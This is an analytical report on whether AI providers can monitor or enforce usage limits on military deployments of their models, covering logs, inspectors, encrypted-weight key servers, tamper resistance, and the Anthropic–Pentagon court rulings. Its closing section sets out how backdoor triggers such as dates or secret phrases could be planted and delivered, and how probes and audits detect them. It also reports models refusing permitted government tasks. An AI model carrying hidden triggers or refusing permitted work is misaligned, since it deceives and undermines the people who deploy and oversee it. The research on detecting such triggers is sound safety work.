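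Making the log trustworthy is harder, since the people whose conduct it records also control the device. A partial remedy is to put a fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one. If someone deletes the 500th entry, the fingerprint in the 501st no longer matches the entry before it, and an inspector can find the gap. This doesn't help if the user switched off logging before sending a request. Someone with full control of the device could also rewrite the whole chain without being detected, unless a copy of a recent fingerprint was already stored elsewhere.

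A drone that explodes on its target destroys its log, and that flight may be the one the provider most wants to know about. If a drone crashes behind enemy lines, the enemy could recover pictures, positions and orders from it. Commanders therefore have a sound military reason to keep logs short and encrypted, or not to keep them at all. They can send a brief record by radio before the strike, if jamming does not block it and the transmission would not reveal the drone.

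Logs that do come back go to the military. The unit would probably read them first, to find out why a mission failed, and then perhaps intelligence officers and the contractor that maintains the software. The provider would not automatically see them. A log from a secret operation is secret, and a summary can be sensitive too. The military might object even to a weekly count of high-risk prompts, because a sudden jump could reveal that it is preparing an attack. Sending the counts six months late would remove most of that danger, but the provider would also learn of a breach six months late.

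Secrecy also keeps out most outside auditors. An auditor would need a clearance, a reason to see the particular programme, and permission to tell anyone the result. The Pentagon's inspector general and the armed services committees in Congress can examine classified work, but they mainly check whether the military has obeyed the law and its own rules. A lawful use that broke a provider's policy might not interest them.

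### How Anthropic came to ask about the Maduro raid

Anthropic could not read the military's prompts, so it depended on what people told it. The raid that captured Nicolás Maduro in January 2026 is the best-documented case, although the people involved disagree about what happened.

Two sources told Axios that the military used Claude during the Maduro raid as well as in preparing for it, but Axios could not establish what Claude did (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Albergotti (2026) reported in *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* that Claude was on the screens of officials monitoring the raid, though he thought it had played no meaningful part in the capture.

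The Pentagon's side gave several versions of what came next. A senior administration official said Anthropic had asked whether the military used its software in the raid, implying that it might not approve. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), an official said one executive had put the question to another. The Wall Street Journal's sources said an Anthropic employee had asked a Palantir counterpart how the military had deployed the model, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*. Asking how suggests the employee already knew or assumed that the military had used it.

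Albergotti gives the fullest account, based partly on information from a senior defence official. The subject came up at a regular meeting between Palantir and Anthropic. A Palantir executive got the impression that Anthropic disapproved. Alarmed that Anthropic might resist such uses, the executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

Anthropic called that account "false" and said it had not discussed the matter with any partner outside "routine discussions on strictly technical matters". Amodei told Hegseth much the same in person on 24 February, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026).

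These accounts are closer than they first appear. In *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026), Anthropic denies expressing concern, which doesn't rule out its having asked a question. Most likely, someone at Anthropic asked about the raid in a technical meeting and someone at Palantir took the question as an objection. Reporters got the claim that Anthropic disapproved third-hand, from officials who were in a dispute with the company and were relaying a Palantir executive's impression.

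The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California could not tell from the record whether the employee was asking about Claude's ability to do the work, the morality or legality of the operation, or something else. The government did not dispute that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use, and it did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop that use.

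Neither side said that the military had broken Anthropic's rules. Emil Michael called the use "clearly permitted" in his memorandum, and a source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the company's policy in every case. Without records of its own, Anthropic must have relied on assurances from officials and its partners, and on its general knowledge of what they used Claude for.

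The question still did Anthropic a lot of harm. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left troops at risk. He took the worry to Hegseth, and his memorandum later listed the questioning among the reasons for calling Anthropic a supply chain risk. Judge Lin saw no logical reason to fear sabotage because of one question.

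Michael's worry about refusals is reasonable in itself. If a safety stack blocked 1% of permitted requests, as in the earlier example, a headquarters that sent 200 permitted requests during a raid would have about two blocked. This gives the Pentagon a reason to accept classifiers that record requests and reject ones that block them.

Asking questions has serious weaknesses as a way to monitor a customer, though. Anthropic knew to ask about the raid because it was world news, but most uses of Claude are not. It also had to ask a contractor whose more important customer was the Pentagon. Other AI companies now know that the government may treat such a question as a sign of disloyalty, which makes them less likely to ask.

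### What people on site could establish

OpenAI's cleared engineers are better placed than Anthropic was to tell whether usage limits are being kept. An engineer who works alongside the users can find out where the model's answers go by asking an officer or checking the settings that connect the model to other programs. In the example of the two headquarters, ten minutes with the drone software would show an engineer how the answers were being used, which no classifier could detect.

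It is unclear how much the engineers would find out in practice. OpenAI describes their job as helping the government, and if their work depends on a unit's goodwill, they may not want to investigate it. A clearance makes them eligible to see secrets but doesn't give them access to every programme, so they could spend years on a logistics tool and never hear about a targeting one. OpenAI says safety researchers will also be "in the loop", but doesn't say how often they would visit or what they could access.

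Anthropic's experience suggests that a provider may not be able to tell whether its limits are being kept. Ma reports that Michael said the company had become "deeply embedded" in the Pentagon, and that its rivals had been less aggressive about sending engineers to work with customers. This implies that Anthropic had sent engineers too. If so, they either did not know what Claude had done in the raid or could not tell their colleagues.

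Sarah Shoker, formerly of OpenAI, sees a similar gap emerging at the company. According to Glover, she told The Verge that the contract's vague wording lets leaders avoid lying to their employees if the Pentagon uses the model legally "without OpenAI leadership's knowledge".

An independent inspector would have fewer divided loyalties, and would not need to read everything. Suppose the military made 5,000 targeting decisions with a model's help in a year, and no person approved 1% of them. An inspector who checked 300 decisions at random would find at least one of those with a probability of about

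1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

One person could review a sample of 300 files in a few weeks, whereas the classifier in the earlier example produced enough work each day for 42 people. But the inspector has to choose the sample, because the unit could leave out files that show violations. Even then, the sample can't include a strike that nobody recorded.

The table compares a classifier with the two kinds of people, assuming that each does the job competently:

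| Question | Classifier | Provider's engineer on site | Inspector who chooses the records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a request openly ask for something forbidden? | Usually | Only if the engineer reads it | Yes, for requests in the sample |
| Where does the answer go? | No | Yes, for systems the engineer works on | Yes, for systems open to inspection |
| Did a person approve the strike? | No | Sometimes, from being there | Yes, if the records are complete |
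| Did that person really consider it? | No | Perhaps, from watching the work | Partly, from how long each approval took |
| Is another copy of the model running elsewhere? | No | Only by hearing about it | Only with access to every site |

No American AI company is known to have inspectors of this kind on classified military networks. Setting up such a team would be slow, since the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret facility clearance. The provider would also need the Pentagon's consent, perhaps through an audit clause in the contract.

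The inspectors would then need permission to report what they found. A full account of a forbidden strike would be secret, so executives without clearances could not read it. The two sides could agree in advance that the inspectors' report will always include one unclassified sentence stating whether the military broke the usage policy during the past year. OpenAI could act on that sentence without learning where the strike took place or whom it killed.

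## Could technical locks carry a provider's limits onto a device it does not run?

Unlike an inspector, who can report a forbidden strike only after it has happened, a technical lock would keep the model from running unless the device met conditions the provider had set in advance. The best-developed approach is confidential computing, in which a processor blocks access to part of its memory, even by the machine's owner. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a provider could use it to deploy a model on a customer's premises, or at the edge, without giving the customer readable weights. Claude Gov evidently had no such lock, since the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means.

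### From encrypted file to running model

The lock needs a device with a suitable processor and a key server, which can be anywhere the device can reach. It works like this:

1. Before delivery, the provider encrypts the weights with a long random number, the key. Anyone who copies the files from the device gets only scrambled data.
2. When the device starts, it loads a small program into the protected area. The hardware stops the rest of the machine, including the operating system, from reading that area.
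3. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret that only the chip has. This signed statement is the attestation report.
4. The device sends the report to the key server, which checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved programs.
5. If the program is on the list, the server sends the key, encrypted so that only this protected program can open it.
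6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.
7. When the key expires, the program erases the key and the readable weights, and has to ask again.

The expiry in step 7 has to be part of the program, because a server cannot take back a key it has already sent. The server can still require the expiry code, since a program without it would have a different fingerprint and would never get a key.

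Companies already sell most of this. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the customer decides when to start the model and whether to keep it available, but cannot read the weights. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a commercial product in which an outside service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the attestation reports. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the protection slows a model with 8 billion parameters by under 7% and one with 70 billion by almost nothing. But these products run on server processors and data-centre graphics cards, so they suit a portable field server better than a small drone.

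Engineers designed such protections mainly to keep out hostile software, and an owner who physically holds the hardware can weaken them. A lock would therefore work better on a customer that broadly means to keep its promises than on one determined to break them. It would still have some value against a determined customer, because breaking a lock is deliberate and the customer could not later pass it off as a misreading of the usage policy.

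### What the attestation report proves

The provider can see from the report which program is running, and that program can check the weights' fingerprint before loading them. This would restore some of the control a provider loses when it hands over an ordinary copy. If the provider builds its classifiers into the approved program, an engineer who removes them gets no key. Because the holder cannot read the weights, it also cannot retrain them or remove the model's refusals.

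*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a more detailed scheme, which creates a signed certificate that a particular model produced a particular output from specific inputs and standing instructions. A provider could use this to detect that somebody had changed the standing instructions from "summarise these reports" to "rank these targets". But a user could instead type "rank these targets" as an ordinary request. The certificate contains only fingerprints of the request and the answer, so a provider that isn't allowed to see the text would learn nothing about its content.

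Cryptographers can also prove which model produced an answer without protected hardware, but doing so slows inference by several orders of magnitude, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. If inference were 1,000 times slower, a drone order that takes 1.5 seconds to write would take 25 minutes.

None of these methods shows how the model's answer is used. In the earlier example, two headquarters send a model the same photograph, one to inform an analyst and the other to feed a drone. Both would send the key server identical reports and receive their keys.

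In principle, the provider could extend the lock to enforce human approval directly. The model would encrypt its answers so that only a second approved program could read them, and that program would show each target to an officer and pass on only those the officer accepts. But the military would have to let an AI company approve part of the software that commands its weapons, which is a far larger concession than accepting a locked model. The lock also would not make the officer think about each target before pressing the button.

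### Thirty days without contact

A key server can deny access only when a device requests a key. A laptop that must work for 30 days without contact needs a key that lasts 30 days. If the provider withdraws permission an hour after the laptop leaves base, the model keeps working for almost the whole month.

More frequent contact gives the provider only limited extra control. If the laptop gets a fresh 30-day key every week, it always has between 23 and 30 days left. The provider could send a cancellation at the next contact, but the military controls the network and could block it. The provider can rely only on the expiry date, and only if the protected program has a trustworthy clock.

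Shorter keys give the provider more control and the soldier a less dependable tool. Suppose 1,000 devices each have a 70% chance of reaching the key server on any given day, and get a new key whenever they do. A device is without a valid key if it has failed to make contact for as many days in a row as the key lasts. With a key that lasts *n* days, the expected number of dead devices is

1,000 × 0.3ⁿ.

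| Key lasts | Longest wait before a withdrawal takes effect | Devices without a valid key on an average day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 300 |
| 3 days | 3 days | 27 |
| 7 days | 7 days | Fewer than 1 |
| 30 days | 30 days | Almost none |

The formula that makes a week look like a good compromise assumes that contact on one day is independent of contact on the next, which isn't true under jamming. With a seven-day key, a unit jammed for ten days would lose the model on all its devices after the seventh, quite possibly in the middle of a battle. A submarine on a 60-day patrol without contact would lose its model halfway through even with a 30-day key.

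The provider could issue keys that stay valid longer for longer missions. The military would then have to tell the key server which units were about to go silent and for how long, and an enemy would want that information.

A provider could also limit the number of requests instead of the number of days. *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026) proposes letting the provider cap how many times, or how often, a device can run a neural network. The scheme is meant for devices much too small for a large language model, but the same idea applies to larger ones. A laptop that normally handles 1,000 requests a day could get an allowance of 30,000 for the month. If fighting pushed its use up to 5,000 a day, the allowance would run out in six days. A battle is likely to bring both the heavy use that exhausts a fixed allowance and the jamming that makes an expiring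 key fail.

### Limits trained into the weights

A limit built into the weights needs no key server, so it works even without a network connection, as in a submarine. But it is hard to preserve once someone else has the weights in readable form.

A model's refusals hold up poorly against tampering. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal or a useless reply, to 1, for full and convincing help, and counted a result only if the model's score on a general test fell by no more than 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 after at least one kind of tampering, including five that other researchers had specially trained to resist it.

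Removing knowledge works better than training a model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For one, they discarded every document containing two or more terms from a list associated with biological threats, about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much retraining as the best safeguards added after training can withstand. But the models could still use such material when somebody supplied it in the prompt.

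Removing words and phrases from training data weakens a capability more than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical words and phrases from otherwise acceptable documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was as weak on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents, it was only as weak as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

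Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. At about a billion parameters, the model with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens and the suppressed one needed 2.09 million, roughly 20 times as many. That is a large improvement, and it grew with the size of the model. But the original training took about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.6 billion, so the share needed to undo the suppression was

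2.09 million ÷ 20.6 billion ≈ 0.01%.

The test in *Deep Ignorance* measured answers to biology questions, not text prediction, so its 300 million tokens are not comparable with these figures. Either amount is small for an army. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that even thousands of retraining steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They write that enough retraining on enough data can undo any safeguard, so a developer can at most make doing so onerous. Encrypting the weights would help more here than better filtering, because it prevents retraining for as long as the encryption holds.

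Filtering is also poorly suited to the limits in this dispute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that it works better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. A provider can leave out much of virology because few of its customers need it, but autonomous warfare and mass surveillance are not fields of knowledge. A model that could not help to find targets would have to know so little about vehicles, maps and weapons that it would be useless for the intelligence analysis that Anthropic was willing to allow. The military could also supply the missing facts by attaching its own manuals to each request.

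### Tracing a leaked copy or a stray chip

If a copy escapes anyway, the provider may want to prove where it came from. The file fingerprint in an attestation report is unsuitable because changing one weight changes the whole fingerprint. A model fingerprint has to survive such changes. Some methods, such as *SELF* (2025), look for statistical patterns in the weights, but they require access to the files, which a thief is unlikely to give. *iSeal* (2025) covers the case where a thief offers the stolen model only as an online service. The owner builds a secret signature into the model during training and later checks for it by sending the service questions.

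A provider could put a different fingerprint in each customer's copy of a model, or even in each drone's. If a rival army's chatbot later gave the telltale answers, the provider and the Pentagon would know which lost device the model came from. It is less certain that the fingerprint would survive. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports that earlier tests mostly covered ordinary changes to a model, not a host's attempts to hide its origin. A fingerprint also doesn't help against an authorised customer, because it only identifies the model, and the Pentagon never denied that it was running Claude.

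Other proposals, meant to counter smuggling, would make the chips report where they are. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (CSET and Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of the annual defence act, would require some way of verifying where exported chips are. The chip industry's association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia representatives privately told Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could track its chips.

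The bill would allow inspections or company declarations as well as signals from the chip. With signals, a trusted server can time the chip's reply. Light travels about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre, so a reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds comes from a chip no more than

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km of uncertainty.

A provider could try to enforce a cloud-only term by releasing keys only to chips that respond from near an agreed data centre. This check could show whether a chip was in Virginia or the Persian Gulf, but not whether it was inside the data centre or in a truck parked outside. A field unit keeping radio silence would not respond. The Chip Security Act would not help a provider impose such a check on the Pentagon. The committee text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026)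 covers chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, and its purpose is to help the government detect smuggling.

More ambitious designs would have the chip itself enforce rules. Under RAND's "offline licensing" proposal, which *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) summarises, a chip would stop working without a valid licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a more flexible design, in which a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure monitors every instruction and data transfer to and from the main chip. Developers might be able to add licences to existing chips through a software update, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges this "very unlikely to be secure against state actors", and the Pentagon is among the most capable of those.

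These proposals mostly aim to detect or prevent large training runs, where the amount of computing matters. A provider could use a chip that counts operations to see that a field server had been running all night, but not to see what it had written, because a 500-word target list takes about as many operations as a 500-word canteen menu.

### The shut-off the military fears

If the lock works perfectly, a provider that objects to a war can stop renewing keys, and every copy of its model in the field will stop working within 30 days. In court, Anthropic could answer the Pentagon's fear of a shut-off by saying that it had no access to the deployed model. A provider with this kind of lock would not have that defence, and the Pentagon's fear would be justified.

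Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Pentagon's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the argument more carefully for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of mission-critical AI creates "operational uncertainty" if it reserves control over lawful uses. A commander planning an attack for a given day has to know that the model will work that day. If a factory stops selling shells, the army can still fire the ones in its depots, but a locked model would be more like shells that the factory could disable after selling them.

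This could happen even if the provider acted in good faith. Hackers could break into the key server, or an enemy could bomb it. The company could go bankrupt, or a court could order it to suspend the service. A mistake might be the most likely cause. A routine security patch changes the fingerprint of the protected program, and if nobody adds the new fingerprint to the approved list, the server will refuse every patched device. If a thousand laptops with keys that expire after three days received the patch on Monday, all of them would be unusable by Thursday.

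This is a strong objection to a lock the provider controls, but a weaker one to locks in general. Military radios already depend on encryption keys that expire on a schedule, and armed forces accept the inconvenience because they issue the keys themselves. They also have their own reason to encrypt the weights on any drone that might crash in enemy territory.

### Could somebody else hold the key?

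One compromise would leave the key server with the provider but give commanders an emergency override. An officer could extend an expired key without asking anyone, and the protected program would record the override. The server would require that record before issuing the next key. The soldier would keep a working tool, while the provider could no longer stop the use and would learn only that an override had taken place, not the reason for it.

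Another option is to split the key so that no party can use it alone. Suppose the key is the number 7. An engineer picks a straight line that passes through 7 at *x* = 0, such as *y* = 3*x* + 7, and gives the provider the point (1, 10), the Pentagon (2, 13) and a third party (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key where it crosses the *y*-axis. One point alone reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the *y*-axis anywhere. Real systems use the same idea with enormous numbers.

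The provider could not then shut the model off by itself, since the Pentagon and the third party could still renew the key. Nor could the Pentagon keep using the model alone after a breach. In a dispute the third party would decide, and it would need to know what the military had done with the model. It could not learn this from the lock, so it would need security clearances and access to the records, as an inspector would. The Pentagon would hardly accept a foreign company or institute as the third party, and an American one would be open to government pressure. Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

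A third party with a narrower job is more realistic. In Cohere's product, Intel's service checks whether an attestation report is genuine, but does not check the customer's conduct. A military version could renew keys automatically for any device running the approved model and safety software, under rules that neither side could change alone. This would assure the provider that its classifiers were still in place and the military that nobody could withhold a key over a disagreement about a war. But the provider could not withdraw the model after a breach.

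The government could also hold the key. This would remove the supplier's veto, and on an air-gapped network it may be the only practical arrangement, since devices there cannot reach a server at the provider's offices. A key server run by the Pentagon would protect the weights on captured devices and stop a unit from removing safety software without higher approval. The Pentagon could also forward the attestation reports to the provider. This arrangement would work best if an office separate from the units using the model, such as the inspector general's, ran the server. That office could refuse a key to a colonel who broke the rules, but it is unlikely to refuse one to the Secretary of War over a use that the law allows and the supplier's policy forbids.

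## Does training the next version give a provider control?

Even if the government held every key, it would still depend on the provider for the next version of the model. Government lawyers fell back on this point once they had stopped claiming that Anthropic could interfere with a running system. At its strongest, their case has four steps:

1. Models improve so fast that the military will soon need a successor to any version it installs.
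2. The provider trains that successor, and so largely decides what it will refuse to do.
3. Nobody can read through billions of weights and list a model's refusals, so no buyer can fully inspect what it receives.
4. A provider that objects to some lawful uses could therefore restrict them in the next version without touching the installed one.

The argument applies equally to a model in a data centre and a model on a drone, because the provider shapes both in training.

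Anthropic openly shapes Claude this way by training it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. The D.C. Circuit quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who said the principles include "respecting values such as individual privacy and political freedom". A model trained on them might refuse a surveillance task even if nobody at Anthropic had the Pentagon in mind.

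Users can rarely talk the model out of such training. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make*, cites independent researchers who used automated tests to try to pressure and trick Claude 4.6 Sonnet over dozens of turns. The model broke its constitution 2% of the time, which is too rare for an officer to rely on when planning an operation. Someone with readable weights could probably remove the refusals, as researchers have done with open-weight models, but it isn't clear that the Pentagon ever had Claude's weights in that form.

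### The appeals court's ruling

The D.C. Circuit heard the case on 19 May 2026. Judge Gregory Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both concerns would apply to any large language model, including the ones that replaced Claude.

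Katsas made a more specific argument in the ruling of 25 September (No. 26-1049), which he wrote for himself and Rao. The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, whose section 4713 lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier to reduce "supply chain risk". The majority read that phrase to include the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product's design to "deny" its function. They held that Anthropic met this definition by training Claude to refuse some tasks. They considered the company's motives irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

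Anthropic told the court it had no remote kill switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He did not need to find that Anthropic could reach an installed model, because the Pentagon would have to replace that model anyway.

The majority relied on evidence of open restrictions. Claude had refused tasks for government users more than once, and a dispute over its use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon "uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended". This is weak evidence that Anthropic would secretly cripple a future model. But on the majority's reading, the government didn't have to show that, because a restriction the company admits to also denies a function.

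That reading covers every major provider, because they all train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI's head of national security partnerships had said that the Pentagon did not mind what OpenAI's models refused. The law permits but doesn't require the Secretary of War to exclude such a supplier, so he can exclude one company and buy from another that does much the same thing.

He does have to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Excluding Claude only from weapons systems, for example, might have been enough. But the majority accepted that he could prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision increased uncertainty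 for contractors.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

At the May hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*). In her later dissent, she focused on the word "manipulate" in the law. Because it ends a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she took it to mean intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. On that reading, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

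She also warned about the effect on whichever company replaced Anthropic, which would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

The law's text partly supports each side. Congress had already passed a similar law that covered only an "adversary" who might "subvert" a system, and in 2018 it chose broader words, which favours Katsas. But it kept "sabotage" and "maliciously", which would be odd in a law that also covered a supplier openly declining to offer a feature. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's statements suggest it had different threats in mind.

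Henderson's distinction is also useful outside the law. Only a hidden limit gives a provider any control over an operation. If the provider announces that its next model will not select targets, the Pentagon can buy another model before it needs one. The Pentagon may find out about the same limit during an attack if the provider trains it in secretly.

### Why Judge Lin ruled the other way

A month earlier, on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin had set aside a separate designation the Pentagon had made under an older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. Lawfare traces that law to an attack in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks.

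Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model". The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only trust set Anthropic apart, and the government said it had lost that trust partly because of the company's hostility in the press.

Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its contractors can test each new Claude model before using it, and that the Pentagon did not explain in its record why such tests would miss hidden biases.

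Lin also found the government's behaviour hard to reconcile with its fears. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. The NSA is part of the Department of War, so part of the department was apparently installing a new Anthropic model while its lawyers argued that new Anthropic models were dangerous. The government could have answered that finding software flaws is less risky than helping to run a war, but it gave Lin no evidence to explain the difference.

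The two laws have similar wording, but the differences mattered:

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" |
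| Effect on the system or product | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
| Version that mattered most | The one already installed | The next one |
| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The court upheld the exclusion, 2–1 |

A company that openly trains its model to refuse some requests can meet the newer definition without meeting the older one. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the older law.

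The courts also considered different timescales. Lin focused on the Pentagon's original claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon could keep depending on Anthropic for years, and over that period the lack of a kill switch matters much less.

But Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about things that neither definition explains. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of what it said. Lin ruled that the government should have heard Anthropic before acting against it, while the D.C. Circuit thought a hearing afterwards was enough.

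Lin and Katsas also weighed Claude's refusals differently. Lin saw no sign that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had considered the refusals it encountered malicious or even negligent. Katsas counted refusals of government requests as support for the exclusion.

### The appeals as of December 2026

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) sets out the company's four arguments:

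- The majority's reading of the law gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, with no need for evidence of hostility or bad motive.
- The Secretary skipped the advance notice that Congress requires, citing urgency in a single sentence, and the majority wrongly treated this as harmless.
- The Constitution also required notice, and an American company ended up with "less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations".
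- Hegseth's public attacks on Anthropic's "ideology" are evidence of retaliation, which the majority failed to recognise.

The petition also repeats Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon raised the danger of new versions only after its first argument had failed. This is a fair criticism of how the government made its case, but the later argument may still be sound.

No ruling on the petition had been reported by early December. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. If the full court agrees to rehear the case, it will ordinarily cancel the panel's judgment. That would not by itself let Claude back into the Pentagon, since the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion while the case continued.

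Lin's ruling removed only the designation under the older law, so Anthropic has won one case and is still excluded. WIRED reported that both rulings could face years of appeals.

### Could testers find a hidden limit?

Neither ruling settles whether the Pentagon could detect a limit that a provider had hidden in a new version, which depends on what triggers the limit.

An ordinary refusal is the easiest to find, because the model refuses whenever someone asks for the forbidden thing. If a limit affects a share *p* of realistic requests, testers have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once after about

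3 ÷ *p* tests.

Testers need about 3,000 test requests, which software can run in an afternoon, to detect a limit that affects one request in 1,000. They need about three million to detect one that affects one in a million. The test requests also have to resemble real work, so people who know the work have to write them or supply old ones.

A trigger unrelated to the task is harder to find. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. Training a model against examples of its own bad behaviour could make it better at recognising its trigger, so it looked safe in tests.

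Testers who suspect that the trigger is a date can try every date. Three years contain about 1,095 dates, so trying 100 standard requests with each takes about 110,000 tests. A secret phrase is much harder to find this way. Four words chosen at random from a list of 2,000 give 16 trillion combinations, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 500 years.

A provider that could not log in to the military's servers would still have to get the phrase into a prompt. It could publish the phrase in a report and hope that an analyst gave the report to the model. This would be the closest a provider without access could come to a remote kill switch, but it could not reliably choose when the phrase reached the model or know whether it had worked. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic or any other supplier has done this to the Pentagon.

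Testing also has a theoretical limit. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant a trigger that no feasible amount of questioning will reveal. The proof does not show that such triggers are easy to build into a large language model.

Testers do better if they can look inside the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the software that scored its answers, then asked four teams to work out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed.

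In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues applied a simple statistical test to the numbers inside the models with the year trigger as the models ran. They could tell almost perfectly when a model was about to misbehave, but cautioned that a trigger planted for an experiment might be easier to spot than one that arose naturally.

A provider that encrypts its weights to keep control of them also prevents the buyer from making these checks. The Pentagon would have more reason to fear hidden limits in an encrypted model than in one it could inspect. The two sides could let government specialists examine the weights at the provider's offices, where they could run any test but not take a copy.

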